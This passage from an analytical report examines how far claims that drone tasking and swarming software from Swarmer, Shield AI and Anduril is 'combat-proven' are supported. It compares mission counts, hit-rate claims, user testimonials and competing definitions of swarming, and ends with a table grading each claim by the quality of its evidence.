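| Reported in combat | Lasar's Group | Up to 5 | The pilot takes over one bomber at a time |

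## What "combat-proven" means when companies say it

An arms company that calls its software combat-proven usually means that soldiers have used it in a war. A buyer may also take the term to mean that the software worked and that soldiers did better with it than without it. The difference between these meanings is small for a rifle, because everyone agrees what a rifle should do. Tasking software can take over one or several parts of a mission, on one drone or ten, so people can agree that it was used in a war and still disagree about what it did there.

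Four questions make such claims easier to compare.

1. Was the named software in use? LUCAS drones struck Iran, but without Hivemind on board.
2. Did it control more than one vehicle? Ten thousand flights by single drones are no evidence of coordination.
3. Which parts of the mission did it perform? If a pilot flies a drone to a tank and software steers the last 500 metres, the hit is evidence for terminal guidance and nothing else.
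4. Who counted the result, and what did they compare it with? Ukraine's defence ministry reported that a battalion had doubled its deliveries, but gave no starting number.

### Swarmer's 100,000 missions

Swarmer's mission count is the largest combat figure in this field. In October 2025, Euromaidan Press put it at over 82,000. By February 2026, Swarmer claimed more than 100,000 missions since April 2024, and it repeated that figure with its results in November (Swarmer, 2026).

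The figures up to February are consistent. Swarmer's 82,000 missions in 18 months average about 4,600 a month, and at that rate the total would have passed 100,000 in February, when the company announced it. By November it would have reached about 140,000. "More than 100,000" would still be true, and Swarmer may simply like the round number. But a listed company has good reason to publish a higher figure if it has one, so the missions may have slowed down. That would fit with Swarmer's warning that it expects no more revenue from what used to be its largest customer in Ukraine.

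It is harder to tell what counts as a mission. The February announcement refers to missions that Swarmer had "completed", and the November one to missions that its software had "supported". Supporting a mission could mean running the whole attack or only flying the drone to the area. Neither announcement specifies whether three drones attacking one trench count as one mission or three.

The Ukrainian officer who described the trench attacks to The Wall Street Journal said his unit had used the software a little over 100 times in about a year, typically with three drones. At that rate, one unit would fly about 180 such operations between April 2024 and February 2026. Reaching 100,000 would take about 550 units, or about 180 if Swarmer counts each drone's flight separately. Many of the missions may have been less ambitious than the trench attack, which is a simpler explanation than the software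 spreading that widely or other units using it far more often.

Two statements by Swarmer executives support this. Fink told investors that pilots still took the shot in many early missions. In October 2025, when Swarmer had logged more than 82,000 missions, Kupriienko told Euromaidan Press that operators ran fewer drones than they could because "we're only beginning to fully integrate systems with partners at scale". A company that had already flown tens of thousands of large-group missions would be unlikely to say that.

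The count is more useful as a measure of experience. Swarmer says the missions have produced terabytes of data for its machine-learning models, and even a drone flying alone through jamming can produce useful data. The company also makes the much bigger claim that this data lets it reproduce the performance of advanced pilots "at scale". To support that claim, Swarmer would have to publish how often its software and experienced pilots hit similar targets under similar jamming, which it has not done.

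### A number for investors

Erik Prince, who founded the private military contractor Blackwater and is now Swarmer's non-executive chairman, cited the 100,000 missions in a letter to prospective shareholders, which CBS News quoted. Swarmer is the source of the figure in its own statements, Prince's letter and the CBS report, though a reader who sees all three may take them for independent sources.

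The setting makes the figure somewhat more credible. American law penalises companies that mislead investors about important facts, so Swarmer would be taking a serious risk if it had invented the missions. It has much less legal reason to explain that a mission might involve one drone and a pilot, as long as its statement is literally true and investors do not ask.

Swarmer also currently gets more of its money from investors than from customers. The company had $25.3 million in cash at the end of June, up from $9.3 million six months earlier, mainly because it had raised capital, according to *Ukrainian drone software developer Swarmer increased loss to $7.3 million* (2026). By 10 August it had received another $17.9 million from selling shares, about 75 times its revenue for the first half of the year.

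Low revenue neither confirms nor disproves the mission count, since a unit can use one licence for hundreds of flights. Customers hold options on further software updates that could bring the value of Swarmer's agreements to about $14.2 million. If Ukrainian units and manufacturers take up those options after using the software for a while, that will be better evidence of its worth in battle than another mission count.

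### From one hit in ten to ten in ten

Shield AI's most striking combat claim is that one-way attack drones carrying its software went from one hit in ten to ten in ten. The company is clear that its software was on board, but a buyer can't use the claim without also knowing the number of launches, the period they cover and the source of the count.

Suppose the figures literally mean that a unit hit with one of ten drones without the software and with all ten using it. As in the TFL-1 trial, ten hits out of ten could come from a true hit rate of only 74%, and one hit in ten could come from a true rate as high as 39%. Even with that much bad luck in the first batch and good luck in the second, the true hit rate would have nearly doubled, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

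The choice of batches is a bigger worry. If a company has results from 15 units and advertises only the best, the figure can be accurate but misleading. The second ten drones may also have had better pilots, easier targets or less jamming. And "ten in ten" may not describe ten launches, because people often use such phrases to mean "hardly ever" or "nearly always". In that case, there is no sample to examine.

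Shield AI's claimed improvement starts at the bottom of CSIS's range for manually controlled drones (10 to 20%) and ends above its range for drones that navigate by themselves (70 to 80%). The claim of a large improvement is therefore believable, but it doesn't justify planning a raid on the assumption that every drone will hit.

The software would be a good purchase even with a far smaller improvement. At the prices Newdick reported, an attack drone costs about $7,000 without the software and $8,000 with it. A $7,000 drone that hits one time in ten costs $70,000 per hit. With the software, the cost per hit would be

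- $8,000 if every drone hits,
- $16,000 if half of them do,
- $70,000 if the hit rate rises only from 10% to about 11.4%.

Shield AI would therefore lose little by publishing a less perfect figure with a proper sample behind it.

None of this is evidence of tasking, because better navigation or terminal guidance would raise the hit rate even if a person had chosen the target and the route. The hit rate is also not evidence that any of the drones worked together.

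### What the V-BAT users vouch for

Shield AI puts its combat record on Hivemind's product page under the heading "Undeniable Battlefield Outcomes". The page does not give the number of missions, targets found or hits. Its evidence is mainly two quotations from users.

The Ukrainian V-BAT operator who praises Hivemind for flights without satellite navigation adds that the aircraft goes "where no other unmanned aircraft can". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Ukraine's long-range attack drones regularly fly much deeper into Russia. The operator may mean that no other reconnaissance drone available to the unit can go there and come back, which would be a considerable achievement. Either way, the operator describes only the transit of a single aircraft, and does not mention giving it a search task or flying two at once.

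A count of V-BAT missions or of targets found would not fill this gap. The count of targets would rise by one whether a soldier watching the drone's video noticed a Russian air-defence launcher or Hivemind planned the search and picked out the launcher by itself. To distinguish these cases, Shield AI would have to report how many targets its software detected before a person did, and how many of the software's detections were wrong.

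The other quotation is from the Yamam, the Israeli police's counter-terrorism unit: "Hivemind saved many lives in combat." This is better than an anonymous endorsement, since the Yamam could object if it had never said so. But the quotation does not identify the drone, the operation or what the software did. The drone was probably Shield AI's small Nova quadcopter, which explores buildings before people enter them. It could certainly save a life by finding a gunman before an officer does.

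If it was the Nova, this old product is a better example of tasking than the much larger V-BAT. An order to explore a building leaves the route to the software, because nobody knows the floor plan in advance. But it would still be a task for one vehicle over a few minutes, much more limited than sending a group of aircraft to hunt for launchers.

Shield AI also says that Hivemind flew "the first fully autonomous combat mission" in 2018. The timeline further down the same page describes the event as the first AI pilot "deployed in combat". This is a weaker claim, because soldiers can deploy a drone in combat and still make most of the decisions. The stronger claim depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Cruise missiles were flying themselves to targets decades earlier, so Shield AI must mean software that makes choices on the way. The company lists "coordinated multi-agent teaming and swarming"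 among Hivemind's offerings for "today's fight", but neither description of the 2018 event refers to more than one aircraft.

### Anduril's drones in Ukraine

Anduril's record in Ukraine shows how asking the same questions protects a company from unfair criticism. The November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that revealed the trouble with the Navy's drone boats also covered the Altius, a small drone that Anduril sells in an armed version. Soldiers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, found that their Altius drones crashed and failed to hit their targets, and stopped using them in 2024.

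This is a press report of combat use, which is better evidence than most of the successes above have. The people complaining had used the drone in the war and had nothing to sell. But the Journal relied on people familiar with the matter and did not report the number of launches or the share that failed.

Early versions of the Ghost, Anduril's small helicopter drone, struggled with Russian jamming, and Anduril later brought out a redesigned model, the Ghost X. Jamming also defeated many other American drones in the first years of the war, including early V-BATs, so the Ghost's trouble reflects how poorly American companies had prepared for Ukraine more than any failing particular to Anduril.

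Anduril replied that setbacks are a normal part of developing weapons. That defense is weaker here than it would be for a failed test, because the SBU's soldiers were trying to hit Russian targets. The redesign of the Ghost is a better answer because it shows that the company learned from a failure in the field.

Most of these faults seem to concern the aircraft. A drone that crashes has a problem with its airframe, flight controls or navigation, and one that misses may have poor terminal guidance or have lost its link. The SBU's complaint does not mention orders that went to the wrong drone or a group that divided its work badly. It is also unclear whether the soldiers were sending tasks through Lattice at all, so tasking may have worked or may never have been tried.

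Jamming is a partial exception, because it can keep a drone from receiving a task or from carrying it out in the right place. So the Ghost's problems would matter to a commander deciding whether to rely on tasking, even though the tasking software was not at fault.

However, if the failure of an Altius doesn't count against Lattice, Anduril can't cite a successful Altius strike as evidence for Lattice unless somebody documents what Lattice did during the attack.

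### Two sceptics

Tollast, writing for RUSI, judges that swarms have not been used on any meaningful scale in Ukraine, but he does not doubt the technology. He writes that one person can control 100 drones today, and that it would not be hard to give a salvo some ability to change course or turn back when it meets jamming. A Ukrainian specialist described the combat swarm to him as "the holy grail", which suggests that Ukrainian units do not yet use it routinely.

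He prefers the term "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" for what exists now, which includes a ground team, or even one person, directing dozens of long-range drones through a planning app. He thinks sceptics would be wrong to conclude from the lack of true swarms in Ukraine that controlling many drones at once has little value, because such software speeds up planning for a large attack.

Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, told Janes on 15 July 2026 that "swarming software exists, but it is not combat proven yet" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*). By then, Swarmer had been advertising more than 100,000 combat missions for five months.

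Pavlenko was speaking mainly about Russia. He said its forces launch hundreds of drones together, but the drones fly 200 kilometres and reach the target area at different times, which gives the defenders time to react. At 180 kilometres an hour the flight takes 67 minutes, and a drone that is only 5% slower arrives three and a half minutes late. If the drones shared their positions, the early ones could wait for the rest, but Pavlenko said Russian forces had not yet achieved swarming. He said they also struggle to attack a distant area with more than ten piloted drones at once.

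Some of the weapons in these attacks carry radios that form a *mesh network*, in which each one relays messages for the others. Pavlenko nevertheless rejects the term "swarm" and calls such an attack a "combination attack", because it mixes Shaheds, jet-powered drones, ballistic missiles and other weapons.

His job gives him an excellent view of what Russia sends at Ukraine. He may not know about every Ukrainian unit that has tried Swarmer's software, and when he called the software unproven, he may have meant Russia's software or swarming in general. His remark is strong evidence that Russia does not have working swarms, and more moderate evidence about Ukraine.

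### How both sides can be right

Pavlenko defined swarming as software that coordinates several drones to strike a target "without operator involvement". Swarmer says a person always makes the decision to strike. If that is true, its attacks don't meet his definition, however well the drones coordinate.

What counts as involvement is debatable. By the officer's account of the trench attacks, the operator was arguably involved before the strike but not during it. Pavlenko might still answer that a hundred attacks by one unit, with no published hit rate, have not proved anything.

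The table applies four definitions to three kinds of operation from Ukraine.

| Definition | Swarmer's drones at a trench | Lasar's Group's five bombers | A Russian Shahed salvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator controls several vehicles (Tollast's term for current technology) | Yes | Yes | Not in flight, as far as is known |
| Drones exchange information and divide the work | Yes, for a small part of the work | No | No |
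| Drones are collectively intelligent and react to new situations by themselves (Tollast's "swarm") | Partly, by the company's account | No | No |
| Drones strike together without operator involvement (Pavlenko) | No, if a person approves the strike | No | No |

Swarmer's trench attack can count as a swarm under the second row's definition but not under the fourth's. So an officer who says he uses swarms and a colonel who says they are unproven can both be honest.

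Definitions explain only part of the disagreement with Tollast, because he also wrote about scale, and Swarmer's own figures support him on that point. About 4,600 missions a month is 55,000 a year. Even if every mission had used three drones, that would be about 165,000 drone flights, or one for every 42 of the seven million drones that Ukraine is expected to produce in 2026. The comparison is rough, since some drones fly many times and others never fly. But 100,000 missions can be a great deal of experience for a company that has spent three years in the war and still be a small part of the fighting, and an even smaller part if only a minority of them involved drones that coordinated.

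Detailed public accounts of a few missions would do more to settle the matter than a higher total. For each mission, the unit would have to report how many drones and people took part, what orders the people gave, what the drones decided after that, and what happened to the targets. Comparing these missions with similar attacks by individual pilots would then show whether coordination had helped. Units have good reasons to keep such details from Russia, which is partly why companies can keep using large, vague numbers.

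### Grading the claims

The grades in the table describe who vouches for each claim. A low grade does not mean that the claim is false.

| Claim | More than one vehicle? | What the software did | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer: more than 100,000 combat missions | Not specified | Not specified | Company statement |
| Swarmer: coordinated attacks on trenches | Yes, typically three | Divided a small part of the work, and possibly selected the target | Press report of combat use |
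| Shield AI: from one hit in ten to ten in ten | Not specified | Probably navigation or terminal guidance | Company statement |
| Shield AI: V-BAT flights deep into Russian-held territory | No | Transit without satellite navigation | Company statement for the flights, demonstration for the resistance to jamming |
| Shield AI: "saved many lives" with the Yamam | Not specified | Not specified, possibly exploring buildings | Company statement that quotes a named unit |
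| Shield AI: first fully autonomous combat mission, 2018 | Not specified | Not specified | Company statement |
| LUCAS: used against Iran | Yes, but no evidence of coordination | Nothing by Hivemind, which was not on board | Official confirmation for the drone, none for Hivemind |
| Anduril: Altius failures in Ukraine | Not specified | No evidence that Lattice assigned tasks | Press report of combat use |
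| Ukraine's defence ministry: multi-drone control in use | Yes | Route planning and transit | Official confirmation of use, but no independent check of the doubled deliveries |
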